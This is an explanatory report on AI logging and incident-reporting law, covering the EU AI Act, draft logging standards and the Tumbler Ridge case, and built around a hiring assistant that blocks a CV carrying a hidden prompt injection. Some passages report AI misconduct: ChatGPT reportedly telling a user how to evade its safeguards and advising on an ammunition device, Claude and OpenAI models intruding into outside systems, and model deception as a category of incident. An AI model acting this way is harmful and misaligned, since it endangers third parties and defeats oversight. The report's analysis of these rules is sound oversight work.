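Under the amending law, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a system's original provider normally has to give the new provider documentation and technical access. The original provider is exempt if it has clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. The chatbot's maker might therefore not have to help the employer if its terms of use include a sentence saying this.

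The Act doesn't specify how much use changes a system's purpose. One recruiter trying the chatbot on a single CV is a weaker case for a change than a written company policy to use it on CVs. In both cases, the employer may have no record of the use beyond the recruiter's chat history, which the recruiter can often delete.

### Whether the blocked CV needs an entry

The hidden-text check gave the CV a score of 0.91 and blocked it before the model read it. One view is that Article 12 doesn't require a record of this, because the assistant produced no summary and the block prevented a problem without causing one. The relevant risks are to health, safety and fundamental rights, and an applicant cheating to get an interview hardly threatens any of them. On this view, the entry is an ordinary security record, and the firm can choose whether to keep it.

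The opposite view is based on the effect on candidates, who can lose an interview because of a block. Some blocks are mistakes, as when hireEZ's faster detector flagged CVs for harmless formatting. If such mistakes affect one nationality or ethnic group more than others, the check may discriminate, which is a risk to fundamental rights.

Suppose the assistant blocks 30 of 1,000 harmless CVs that use a template popular in Poland and 10 of 1,000 other harmless CVs. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The firm couldn't see it from any single block, so it needs a record of every block. It also needs to know how many CVs of each kind passed to calculate the two rates.

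*On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) supports this broader reading with a toolkit that turns the Act's requirements into 488 questions for providers of hiring tools. Academic researchers developed the toolkit with staff at the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo. One question, based on Article 12, is which outputs or patterns the provider treats as signs of risk, such as the systematic rejection of candidates from certain linguistic backgrounds. As evidence, the researchers suggest logs of inputs, outputs and metadata, along with automatic alerts when a fairness measure passes a set limit.

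The toolkit has no legal force, and Punzi and colleagues leave its empirical evaluation to future work. Still, the broader reading fits the Act better. Article 12 covers events relevant to situations that *may* result in a risk, so the event doesn't have to be harmful. Even if a block has no bearing on risk, it is relevant to post-market monitoring, because a provider can't assess how well its assistant works without knowing which CVs it refuses to process.

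This reading can go too far, since almost any event might turn out to be relevant. The Act limits it by requiring a level of traceability appropriate to the system's purpose. For a hiring assistant, that plausibly means one entry for each CV it processes or blocks, but probably not one for each time a recruiter scrolls down the page.

It is harder to say whether the entry needs the text of the CV. The firm can count blocks without the text, but needs it to find out whether a block was a mistake. The firm could have someone review each block promptly, record the decision, and delete the text sooner than the rest of the entry. Data protection law may favour this. An outside investigator would then have to trust the reviewer's decision, unless the candidate still had the file.

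A second dispute is whether anyone has to switch the logging on. Article 12 requires the system to "technically allow" recording, and Articles 19 and 26 require companies to keep the logs that the system automatically generates. On a very literal reading, a system could ship with logging switched off, and companies would have no duty to keep logs because none would exist.

That reading is weak because Article 13 requires the instructions to explain, where relevant, how deployers can collect, store and interpret the logs, and Article 26 requires deployers to follow the instructions. Neither company could properly monitor the assistant without records. The hiring firm should still check its default settings, especially if it uses Amazon Bedrock, where invocation logging is off until the customer enables it.

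The Act also doesn't mention tamper-evident logs, although some assessors may look for them. In *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act*, Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues (2025) include them among their checks for human oversight. They took this check from an auditors' manual and say their reading of the law isn't definitive. A plain log doesn't contradict the wording of Article 12, but it would be less convincing in a dispute.

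### Three companies and one log

The hiring firm sells the assistant, an employer uses it, and a third company supplies the model. The hiring firm and the employer must each keep the logs they control. The model company isn't the provider of the hiring assistant, so Article 19 doesn't require it to keep the assistant's logs.

| Record | Who usually controls it | Duty to keep it under Articles 19 and 26 |
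|---|---|---|
| The blocked CV's score, threshold and detector version | Hiring firm | Yes, on the broader reading of Article 12 |
| A completed summary and the versions that produced it | Hiring firm, and perhaps the employer | Yes, for whoever controls it |
| The recruiter's decision to reject the candidate | Employer | Only if the assistant logs it automatically |
| The model company's copy of a prompt and answer | Model company | No |

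These duties may not cover the recruiter's decision, which matters most to the candidate, because Articles 19 and 26 apply only to logs that the high-risk system generates automatically. If the recruiter reads the summary in the assistant and rejects the candidate in a separate applicant database, the assistant may have no record of the rejection. The employer would need to link the two systems, for instance by using the same candidate identifier in both.

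The Act doesn't define "control". Suppose the hiring assistant's vendor stores all the logs on its own servers but lets the employer view and download the past 90 days. The employer could argue that it doesn't control the logs and so doesn't have to keep them. A regulator could reply that anyone who can download the logs can keep them. The regulator's reading is safer for the employer, and also for the candidate, because otherwise the only copy would belong to the vendor, whose product is under suspicion.

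An employer may need more than a retention policy to show that it complies. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, finds that most mid-sized companies have such policies but often can't show that they cover the particular AI system or that anyone knows how to retrieve its logs.

The provider's technical choices also affect which logs it controls. If the hiring firm enables Bedrock's invocation logging and sends the records to its own AWS account, it controls those records. It doesn't control the abuse-monitoring logs that a model company keeps for 30 days. Anthropic's and OpenAI's new systems allow a firm to move from zero data retention to storing prompts in its own cloud account. A regulator could treat the stored prompts as logs of the hiring assistant, and the firm might then have to keep them for six months.

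Article 25(4) is meant to help with what the hiring firm can't see. It requires the firm and the model company to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help the firm needs to comply. The agreement could require the model company to announce model changes in advance and return an identifier with each answer, so the two companies can match their records. The Omnibus made breaches of Article 25(4) punishable by fines.

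The hiring firm may still be in a weak position in these negotiations. Punzi and colleagues point out that model companies have far more technical knowledge and bargaining power than the firms that build on their models. The Act entitles those firms only to fairly general documentation, while regulators can see more. The hiring firm is still responsible for the assistant's compliance.

If the firm runs an openly licensed model on its own server, it controls nearly all the records. Article 25(4) exempts suppliers of many free and open-source components from its requirement for a written agreement, but not suppliers of general-purpose models. It is unclear how a small firm that downloads a model would get a written agreement beyond the standard licence.

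### What a regulator could ask for

Suppose the assistant blocks a CV on 10 January 2028, and the candidate complains to the national market surveillance authority in May, as Article 85 allows. Under Article 21, the authority can then make a reasoned request to the hiring firm for its documentation and access to the logs under its control. Article 26(12) requires the employer to cooperate too.

The authority would probably want the entry for this CV, including the score, the threshold, the detector version and the reviewer's decision. To investigate discrimination, it would also need entries for the other CVs in the same hiring round, including those that passed. The technical documentation should help explain how the firm designed and tested the check, and the monitoring plan should show how the firm looked for mistakes after launch.

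If the candidate complained in August instead, the firm could already have lawfully deleted every log entry from 10 January, provided six months was long enough for the system's purpose. The authority would still have the documentation, but that describes only how the assistant was supposed to treat applicants in general.

The candidate may also have no reason to complain in time. Employers must tell candidates that they are subject to a high-risk system, but don't have to state in this notice whether the system blocked a particular CV. Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions that an employer bases on the system's output. If a recruiter rejects someone because the assistant labelled their CV an attack, the label probably counts as output. But if the CV never appears in the recruiter's list, the employer might argue that it made no decision to explain.

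Equality bodies can also use the records. Since the Omnibus, these bodies request them through the market surveillance authority, which must get the information from the provider or deployer if necessary. The logs could therefore become evidence in a discrimination case even if the hiring firm kept them only to catch attackers.

If OpenAI or Anthropic sold a hiring assistant built on its own model, the AI Office, part of the European Commission, would generally supervise the company as provider. National authorities would still supervise the employers that used the assistant. The AI Office can inspect premises, copy records and order a company to retain data. It can also request information informally, in which case the company may decline to answer, but any answer it gives must be correct.

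The AI Office has five years from the end of an infringement to rule that the company broke the Act and to fine it. Logs may last only six months. An order to retain data protects only what still exists when the order arrives, so the AI Office has a strong reason to issue one early in an investigation.

### Dates, older systems and fines

The Omnibus, which came into force on 27 July 2026, postponed the main high-risk rules because technical standards and national enforcement bodies weren't ready. Articles 12, 18, 19 and 26 will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, including hiring. For high-risk AI in products covered by other EU safety laws, such as medical devices, they will apply from 2 August 2028. The sample log entry for the blocked CV is dated 1 December 2026, a year and a day before the Act would require anyone to keep such an entry.

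The postponement doesn't cover the part of the Act that contains Article 72, so the article has formally applied since 2 August 2026, the general date of application given in European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). But the rules that decide which systems are high-risk are postponed, so it is difficult to see which hiring systems Article 72 could cover before December 2027. The Commission has until 2 September 2027, three months before that date, to publish its guidance and template for the monitoring plan.

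Many existing hiring assistants may not have to meet these duties until later, if at all. A system that goes on the market before 2 December 2027 comes under the Act's high-risk rules only if its design changes significantly on or after that date. If the system is meant for a public authority, such as a city council, its provider and deployer must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design stays the same.

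The Omnibus doesn't define a significant change. Having the assistant rank candidates instead of summarising their CVs would surely qualify, unlike correcting a typo in the prompt template, which surely wouldn't. Replacing the underlying model, which many firms do several times a year, is a less clear case. A firm that claims the exemption would have to show what it did and didn't change, so it has good reason to log model and template versions even if Article 12 doesn't yet apply to it.

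Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)* gives the maximum fine for breaching most duties, including those on logging, as €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover. The maximum for giving authorities misleading information is €7.5 million or 1 percent. The higher amount is the limit for large companies, and the lower amount is the limit for small and medium-sized ones. The Omnibus extended the lower limit to somewhat larger "small mid-caps".

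A small hiring firm with a turnover of €20 million could therefore be fined at most €600,000 for failing to keep its logs, and a large provider with a turnover of €2 billion up to €60 million. The small firm's maximum fine for misleading a regulator would be €200,000. A firm that has lost its logs would do better to admit it than to reconstruct them from memory and present them as the originals.

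### Chinese log rules and American broker records

China's Cybersecurity Law also requires network operators to keep relevant network logs for at least six months, but its focus is network security. Operators must monitor and record how their networks are running and any security events. A blocked attack fits that description more easily than it fits Article 12, whatever the application is for. The law doesn't specify whether a chatbot's logs must include the full text of each conversation.

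Under China's rules on labelling AI-generated content, in force since September 2025, a service may provide content without a visible label if a user asks for it. The service must first make the user's responsibilities clear, and it must keep logs, including information about who received the content, for at least six months. The logs help the authorities trace where unlabelled content came from.

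American rules for broker-dealers, which buy and sell securities for customers or themselves, focus on the content of communications. Rule 17a-4 of the Securities and Exchange Commission requires these firms to keep communications relating to their business for at least three years, and easily accessible for the first two. If a broker's chatbot tells a customer to sell a bond, the firm has to keep the actual message, because an examiner couldn't learn from a hash or a token count what advice the customer received.

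The rule also requires firms to keep electronic records either in storage that nobody can overwrite or in a system with a time-stamped audit trail that records changes and deletions and can recreate the original. The EU AI Act has no equivalent requirement for a hiring assistant's logs.

The broker rule is less clear about an employee's private exchange with a model. A prompt asking for help with a spreadsheet formula may not be a business communication, but a draft recommendation that the employee then sends to a customer is much closer to one. A customer's message to the firm's chatbot is easier to classify, because the firm has received it even if a filter blocks it before it reaches the model. On a plain reading, the firm has to keep the full text for three years.

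## Draft standards for AI system logging

Article 12 states the purposes of logging but, for most systems, doesn't specify what the logs must contain. Technical standards are meant to supply that detail. If the European Commission cites a standard in the EU's Official Journal, a provider that follows it gets a presumption of conformity, which means regulators must assume that its system meets the legal requirements the standard covers unless they have evidence that it doesn't. Following the standard is voluntary, but a provider that designs its logs another way must show that they meet the requirements.

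According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission reviews whether each published standard accurately reflects the Act before the standard can create the presumption.

Two draft standards deal with logging. ISO and IEC, the international standards bodies, are preparing ISO/IEC 24970 for AI systems in general. CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, are preparing prEN 18229-1 for the AI Act.

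In the meantime, people write their own lists of what to log. *ComplianceAtlas* (2026) presents an AI tool that looks for gaps in companies' compliance with the Act. The tool requires six log fields: the system's identifier, the time, a reference to the input, the output, the operator's identifier and any risk flags. It might reject the entry for the blocked CV, because the system never produced an output for that CV.

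### Whether the standards will be ready in time

Smith (2026) reported in *Two standards, one architecture* that, as of June 2026, ISO/IEC 24970 had just reached its final draft and prEN 18229-1 had reached public enquiry, the stage at which national standards bodies collect comments. Public project pages do not show that either has since been published or cited. In early December, StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* still listed ISO/IEC 24970 as a final draft.

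The planned publication date for prEN 18229-1 is 30 May 2027, according to *prEN 18229-1*, a page by the retailer iTeh Standards that previews the draft. The only precedent for how long it might then take to become a harmonised standard is EN 18286, on quality management. Digital Policy Alert records that CEN and CENELEC adopted EN 18286 on 12 July 2026 and that it took effect as a harmonised standard on 14 October, after the Commission cited it. At the same speed, the logging standard would take effect in early September 2027, three months before the duties for hiring systems begin.

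That leaves little room for delay, and the draft reached public enquiry more than 15 months after the due date on iTeh's page. The draft also depends on ISO/IEC 24970 and on prEN 18228, a risk-management standard that was still unfinished in May. A hiring firm can already get a presumption of conformity for its quality management, but it may have to design its logs before it can get a presumption for logging.

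Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, complained to the European Ombudsman that the work on AI standards was not open or inclusive enough. On 27 November 2026, the Ombudsman asked the Commission to make the work more transparent.

### How the two drafts fit together

Smith attributes the division of labour to the Vienna Agreement, under which ISO and CEN have avoided duplicating each other's work since 1991. ISO/IEC 24970 supplies the technical specification. The European draft refers to it, adds what the AI Act requires, and includes an annex mapping its clauses to the Act. A provider would therefore need both documents.

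The November 2025 version of the international draft, previewed in iTeh Standards' *prEN ISO/IEC 24970*, requires logging functions to record events relevant to risk and to system monitoring. The European draft adds events that may point to a substantial modification, such as a change of model that alters what the assistant does. It also has separate sections on helping deployers monitor a system and on biometric identification.

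The two drafts also use "provider" differently. In the international draft, an AI provider is any organisation whose products or services use AI, which would include a recruitment agency that screens candidates with the hiring firm's assistant. The European draft uses the AI Act's definitions, under which the agency would normally be a deployer.

### Which events to log

The European draft defines an event as any change of state or circumstances, including an expected change that does not happen. If a recruiter uploads a CV and no summary appears, that counts as an event. Almost everything else a computer does also counts, so a firm can't use the definition to decide what to log.

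Under the international draft, a firm must consider risk when it decides which events to detect, which of those are relevant, and which relevant ones to log. For the hiring assistant, the firm would first work out how the system could harm people, then choose the events that would reveal such harm.

The European draft's definition of harm covers interference with fundamental rights, even if the person affected doesn't know about it. That could include a candidate who never learns that a filter wrongly removed their CV. Threats to the AI system count as hazards only if they could also harm people. A hidden instruction in a CV is therefore a hazard only if it could harm someone, for example by pushing other candidates down the list. A detector that blocks honest applicants is also a hazard. A security team might log a blocked hidden instruction simply because someone attacked the system.

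The international draft groups the triggers for logging under operation, automated monitoring and human oversight. It lists "potential attack" under operation and "adversarial attack" under automated monitoring, and the blocked CV could plausibly count as either. This strengthens the case for logging it but doesn't quite settle it, because the choice of what to log still depends on risk. A firm that judged blocks harmless to candidates might leave them out and still follow the standard.

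However, the firm must explain and justify in its technical documentation how it decides which events are relevant and which to log. The documentation must also cover privacy limits, data retention and what happens when the logging system fails, for example because its memory is full. A regulator investigating missing entries would then at least have the firm's reasons in writing.

Those reasons may not stay valid. According to the international draft, developers can't fully know what is worth logging until a system is running, and the European draft has a section on continually reassessing what to log. If recruiters noticed that the assistant often blocked a template popular in Poland, a firm that had logged only completed summaries would have good reason to start logging blocks too.

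Risk also affects how long a firm keeps its logs. Under the European draft, firms consider whether the harm from any hazardous situation is irreversible, and the draft links irreversible harm to keeping logs until the harm can be identified and attributed. Candidates rarely get back a job that has gone to someone else, so a hiring firm might well have to treat that harm as irreversible. The log would then be more likely to still exist when the candidate blocked in January complains in August than it would be under the Act's six-month minimum.

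### What an entry should contain

According to the international draft, an entry can include:

- the time of the event
- its source, such as a component or a user
- a code for the type of event
- the data itself, such as an input, an output or an error trace
- a severity or priority level

The word "can" matters here because standards use "shall" for a requirement, "should" for a recommendation and "can" for a possibility. Even timestamps are only recommended in the draft's traceability section.

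A later clause separates required information from recommended information. VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by a German engineering association, combines the two. It lists error details, such as codes and severity, and the steps taken to handle an error, such as retries, fallbacks and notifying the user. It also lists times, component identifiers and, where privacy permits, user identifiers. This list suits a crash better than a blocked CV, because a correct block involves no error and the system can't report a wrong one as an error until somebody notices the mistake.

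The international draft includes a sample data structure only in a non-binding annex, so it doesn't impose a fixed format either. OpenTelemetry, by contrast, specifies field names. Two firms could both follow the draft and still produce logs that a regulator couldn't search with the same query.

### The interaction-trace gap

The European draft describes traceability under Article 12 as the ability to reconstruct enough of how a system functioned to verify that it matched the version on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. An AI assistant used in recruitment could be traceable in this sense even if the recruiter misunderstood every warning it gave.

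*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a paper for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, argues that logs limited to system events are not enough to comply with Article 12 in high-risk work shared between people and AI. Such logs record inputs, outputs, tool calls, model versions and errors, which show what the system did. They may not show who had delegated a decision to it, whether anyone exercised real oversight, or how people and the system recovered from a misunderstanding.

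It proposes a minimum trace with six elements. Authority transitions record when responsibility passes between people and the system. Declared and observed roles show whether an "advisory" tool was making decisions in practice. Oversight checkpoints record when a person was supposed to check something. The next two elements are grounding and repair, terms from research on conversation. Grounding means establishing that both sides understand each other, and repair means fixing a misunderstanding. The last element records who owned the final decision.

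The evidence is thin. The paper compares its trace with other proposals for governing AI agents and applies it to an invented hiring process and to *Moffatt v. Air Canada*. An invented case can show where the extra fields would go, but not how often real logs lack them or whether investigators would reach better conclusions with them.

In *Moffatt* (2024), a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible after its chatbot wrongly told a passenger that they could claim a bereavement discount after travelling. The passenger's screenshot was enough to prove what the chatbot had written. A fuller trace might have shown who at the airline was responsible for checking the chatbot's advice, but the passenger won without one, so the case isn't an ideal example of the need for fuller traces either.

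The ICML paper's legal argument is also open to challenge. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) makes a similar criticism of bare logs but argues that Article 14, on human oversight, supports it better than Article 12. A log could satisfy part of the recording duty without helping to show that anyone could have overseen a particular decision. Article 14 seems the better basis. Article 12 gives the ICML paper some support because it covers events relevant to the deployer's monitoring, but it doesn't mention delegation or repair.

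The standards bodies have similarly separated human oversight from logging. An earlier plan for Part 1 of EN 18229 covered logging, transparency and human oversight together, according to ISS, Serbia's standards institute. Human oversight now has its own draft, prEN 18229-3, which was open for comment in Germany until 7 October 2026, according to DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). Judging the European approach by the logging draft alone therefore makes it look less complete than it is.

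The international draft also covers people more than the criticism suggests. It lists a user override as an example event and defines a "transfer of control" from one controller to another, which resembles an authority transition. But a record of such a transfer doesn't show whether the new controller understood the situation.

Ordinary logs have this weakness in practice. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) points out that a tool history may show that an agent sent a message but not which request authorised the recipient or who could retract it. *Engaged AI Governance* (2026) describes a company that set up Langfuse, an open-source tool for tracing language-model applications, partly to comply with Article 12. The company's engineers could trace each model call, but the log identified only the customer organisation, not the person using the system.

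### The blocked CV under each approach

The table shows what each approach could add to the sample entry for the blocked CV. The values are invented, and the drafts might not require every item.

| Approach | Possible addition | Value for the blocked CV |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 24970 | Event code and severity | Potential attack; high |
| ISO/IEC 24970 | Links to related entries | Upload, block and review |
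| prEN 18229-1 | Hazard that the event helps to analyse | Wrongful exclusion of a candidate |
| prEN 18229-1 | Retention based on possible harm | Until a candidate could reasonably discover the block |
| Interaction trace | Authority transitions | Filter to reviewer, 09:14; reviewer to recruiter, 11:40 |
| Interaction trace | Declared and observed role | Declared: summarises CVs; observed: withheld one for 2 hours 26 minutes |
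| Interaction trace | Oversight checkpoint | Reviewer opened the PDF and was able to release it |
| Interaction trace | Grounding signal | Reviewer saw the hidden line, not just the label "attack" |
| Interaction trace | Repair episode | None |
| Interaction trace | Owner of the final decision | Blank |

The blank in the last row may be the most useful item in the table. The reviewer decided that the attack was real, not that the candidate should be rejected. If the CV then never reached the recruiter's list, the candidate lost the job without anyone deciding to reject them. Neither the sample entry nor an event code or severity level would show this. An employer that had to name the owner of each final decision would notice the blank, and could no longer easily argue that there was no decision to explain.

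### The cost of recording people

Suppose the assistant handles 100,000 CVs a month, and a full interaction trace adds six 500-byte records per CV. The extra 300 megabytes a month would cost almost nothing to store. But if a recruiter takes 20 seconds per CV to confirm who decided and why, the firm's customers would spend about 556 hours a month on this, the work of more than three full-time employees. Reviewing 1 percent of the traces, at three minutes each, would take another 50 hours a month.

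The trace also records data on employees. The time a reviewer spends on a CV helps show whether they checked it, but a manager could use the same figure to rank reviewers by speed. A reviewer who knew this might hurry, or leave the file open while doing something else, and either would make the record less reliable evidence of oversight.

*When Agents Act Unwatched* therefore argues against keeping everything. It recommends limiting what anyone may use the records for, restricting access by role, setting retention periods, and making it possible to extract only the evidence needed for a dispute. The hiring firm could also record reviewers under pseudonyms, as it already does with recruiters.

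The firm could also save time by asking for the full trace only when the assistant blocks a CV. If the assistant blocked 1 percent of CVs, confirming the decisions would take under six hours a month. But if a recruiter rejected 380 of 400 candidates after reading only their summaries, the firm would have no trace of it, and logs should reveal this kind of failure, according to the ICML paper.

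## When a detected incident must be reported

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed her mother and younger brother at home, then five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school, and then herself. Eight months earlier, OpenAI's detector had flagged her ChatGPT account, and its staff had reviewed the account and banned it over conversations involving gun violence. The company did not tell the police, and no statute clearly required it to.

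### What OpenAI found and decided

In a letter to Canada's AI minister on 26 February, OpenAI's vice president of global policy, Ann O'Leary (2026), wrote that an automated system detected the account in June 2025. She said human reviewers then considered whether the user had broken OpenAI's usage policy and whether to refer the account to the police. OpenAI closed the account but "did not identify credible and imminent planning", which was its threshold for a referral. The company said in its first statement, reported in 1130 NewsRadio's *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT account banned in 2025 for references to violence*, that it had flagged the account for "furtherance of violent activities".

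The people now suing OpenAI dispute how it reached that decision. They claim that two employees who reviewed the account thought the threat was credible and recommended contacting Canadian authorities (McIntyre, 2026, *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits*). British Columbia has also sued (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*), alleging that OpenAI's leadership refused its reviewers' advice to tell the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP). No court has ruled on either claim. The chat log can't settle the dispute because it doesn't show what the reviewers recommended. A court would need a record of each recommendation, who overruled it and why, much like the approvals and waivers in the Brown University audit trail.

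OpenAI has a system for spotting banned users who open new accounts, but it also missed the attacker's second account until after her name became public. It then reported that account to the police.

O'Leary wrote that under its current rules, OpenAI would refer the June 2025 account. Reviewers can now refer a user even if the user never mentions the target, means and timing of an attack. Mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. OpenAI also promised a direct contact for Canadian police, better detection of returning users and periodic reviews of its automated thresholds.

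The letter dates the work with outside experts to "several months" earlier, so OpenAI may have loosened its criteria before the shooting. If it did, applying them to accounts it had already banned might have turned up this one. OpenAI agreed to take a second look at past cases only in March, after its chief executive, Sam Altman, met the AI minister, according to Diab, in *Should AI Companies Be Compelled to Report Violent Threats?*

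### Canada's bill and the lawsuits

Two weeks after the shooting, federal ministers threatened to legislate unless OpenAI changed its protocols (Osman, 2026, *Feds threaten legislation unless OpenAI makes changes following B.C. killings*). In June, they introduced Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, which would not oblige companies to report threats to the police.

Instead, companies would have to publish the criteria and processes, "if any", that they use to decide when to notify the police of a risk of death or serious injury. "If any" means that a company could comply by stating that it has no such process. Companies would also have to publish how many notifications they made and in what circumstances. Geist (2026), in *Everything All At Once*, supports this approach and quotes the clauses. A review after five years would consider whether to impose a duty to notify.

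The bill would also require a chatbot to interrupt a user who expresses an intention to kill or seriously injure someone, and direct them to a crisis service where they can talk to a person. This would happen earlier than a police report, but only if the chatbot detects the intention. The magazine Mother Jones reported that ChatGPT had told the Tumbler Ridge attacker how to get around its safeguards by describing mass shootings as fictional or hypothetical. If a user does this, a chatbot may not detect the intention and so may not interrupt.

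The *Digital Safety Act*, the main part of the Canadian bill, would cover chatbots that are "capable" of simulating a sustained human-like relationship, whatever their makers intend. Geist expects that to include ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Inspectors could demand any document they consider necessary to check compliance, which would plausibly include records of referrals. The maximum penalty would be the greater of 10 million Canadian dollars and 3 percent of worldwide revenue.

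None of this is law yet. In early December the bill was before a House of Commons committee, according to MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026). The Canadian Press' *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says* (2026) reports that British Columbia's attorney general welcomed the bill in June but said it fell short of what the province wanted. Some academics and lawyers thought that loopholes and a long timetable might undermine it, Cheng reported for Reuters.

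The courts may establish a duty to warn sooner. OpenAI faces 41 lawsuits in California, and on 18 November it asked a federal judge to dismiss them all. It argues that it had no duty to warn the police and that the First Amendment's guarantee of free speech protects conversations with chatbots. One plaintiff, whose wife died at the school, relies on a California case that requires psychotherapists to protect people their patients threaten, and argues that ChatGPT played a role similar to a psychotherapist's for some users, including the attacker. OpenAI replied that neither it nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist.

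The comparison with therapists is weak in that a therapist knows the patient and is trained to judge danger, while a chatbot company has mostly text. But OpenAI had already assigned people to decide whether the text justified calling the police, so it can't easily argue that it was unable to make that judgement.

OpenAI refused British Columbia's request for the chat logs, Weichel reports. On 3 December the judge hearing the lawsuits ordered the logs released in the court record with narrow redactions, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). The judge set the release for 8 December but held back conversations about making weapons and explosives until the parties propose how to seal them.

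OpenAI had cited the RCMP's continuing investigation and British Columbia's privacy law, but the RCMP hadn't asked for secrecy and the province opposed it. OpenAI also cited the Stored Communications Act, an American law that restricts the disclosure of electronic communications. The judge found that OpenAI hadn't shown that the act applies to ChatGPT. Other companies can still make a stronger argument that the act applies to their services, but they can no longer assume that it will keep their chat logs out of a civil case.

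### Four sets of reporting rules

The EU, California and New York have passed laws on reporting AI incidents. Under these laws, reports go mainly to regulators and emergency agencies and mostly concern harm that has already happened.

Article 73 of the EU AI Act covers incidents involving high-risk systems, and Article 55 covers those involving general-purpose models with systemic risk, which the Act presumes to include any model trained with more than $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations. The safety chapter of the EU's voluntary code of practice sets deadlines for reporting under Article 55. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed the code, and a company that hasn't must show in some other way that it complies with the article. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act apply to "frontier" models, trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations.

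| | Article 73 | Article 55 and the code | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who reports** | Provider of a high-risk system | Provider of a model with systemic risk | Developer of a frontier model | Frontier developer with revenue above $500 million |
| **To whom** | Authority in the country where the incident happened | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | California's Office of Emergency Services | An office in New York's Department of Financial Services |
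| **What counts** | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of fundamental-rights law | The same harms and, under the code, serious cybersecurity breaches | Four kinds of "critical safety incident" | Largely California's definition |
| **Deadline** | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure | 15 days; 10 for a death; 5 for a cybersecurity breach; 2 for critical infrastructure | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours |
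| **When the clock starts** | When the provider or deployer becomes aware of the incident | When the company learns that its model was involved | When the developer discovers the incident | When the developer learns of the incident or has good reason to believe it happened |
| **Records to keep** | No separate period for incident records; the usual rules for logs and documentation apply | Incident documentation, for five years under the code | No incident logs; unredacted copies of published safety documents, for five years | Similar to California's |
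| **In force** | Formally since August 2026, but the rules defining high-risk systems are postponed | Since August 2025; enforceable since August 2026 | Since 1 January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 |

The Article 73 deadlines are the latest a report can be sent. A provider must report as soon as it has established that its system probably caused the harm, and it can send an incomplete report first. It must then investigate, and it may not alter the system in a way that could affect later analysis of the causes until it has told the authorities. A hiring firm that discovered a faulty detector would therefore have to tell the authorities before replacing it and overwriting the old version.

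If blocking CVs that used the template popular in Poland amounted to unlawful discrimination, it could breach fundamental-rights law and so count as a serious incident under Article 73, even though nobody was physically hurt. The hiring firm's 15 days to report could start when the employer noticed the pattern, so the firm needs its customers to tell it quickly.

The code calls for more detail than the other rules do. The first report covers the harm, the chain of events and the model involved. The company then sends updates at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. To describe the chain of events, the company would need the transcript or a customer willing to supply it.

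SB 53 defines its four kinds of critical safety incident narrowly:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), or their theft or alteration, that results in death or injury
- harm from a "catastrophic risk", which involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
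- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk, unless a test was designed to elicit the deception

### The flagged account under these laws

None of these duties applied when OpenAI banned the attacker's account in June 2025. To compare the definitions, suppose the same events began in Germany in June 2028, with all four sets of rules in force.

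When the company banned the account, it would have had nothing to report under any of these rules. Nobody had been hurt, so there was no serious incident under the EU rules. A user's threat to attack a school also fits none of California's four categories of critical safety incident. SB 53's 24-hour rule requires a developer to tell a suitable authority, such as the police, about an imminent risk to life, but only when a critical safety incident poses that risk.

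After the attack, Article 73 still wouldn't apply, because a general chatbot isn't a high-risk system. SB 53 and the RAISE Act wouldn't apply either, because eight deaths are far below the threshold of more than 50, and the company had neither lost control of the model nor lost its weights.

Article 55 might apply, because the Act counts harm that an AI system causes "directly or indirectly". The code gives a signatory ten days to report a death once it learns that its model was involved. The company could argue that the attacker would have done the same without a chatbot, so the contents of the log would matter a great deal. Mother Jones reported that ChatGPT had praised an ammunition device the Tumbler Ridge attacker had made and later advised her on improving it. Such advice would be a stronger reason to report than a conversation in which the model gave neither help nor encouragement.

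Even then, the report would go to the AI Office months after a warning could have helped. The AI Office could use it to demand better safeguards, but it doesn't dispatch police to people's homes.

### An agent's intrusion under these laws

In the intrusions that became known in July 2026, Claude and OpenAI's models broke into outside organisations' systems, but the companies mentioned no injuries in their accounts.

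Article 73 doesn't cover these agents because they weren't high-risk systems. The code of practice fits them best because its category of serious cybersecurity breaches includes cyberattacks. Anthropic identified its first three incidents on 24 July, so a five-day deadline would have expired on 29 July.

It is less clear whether the deadline applied to all three. The AI Act generally excludes research and testing on a model before its release, and one of the intruders was an internal research model. But the code calls for companies to manage risks throughout a model's life, including its development. A company could reasonably either report such an intrusion to be safe or decide that it didn't have to.

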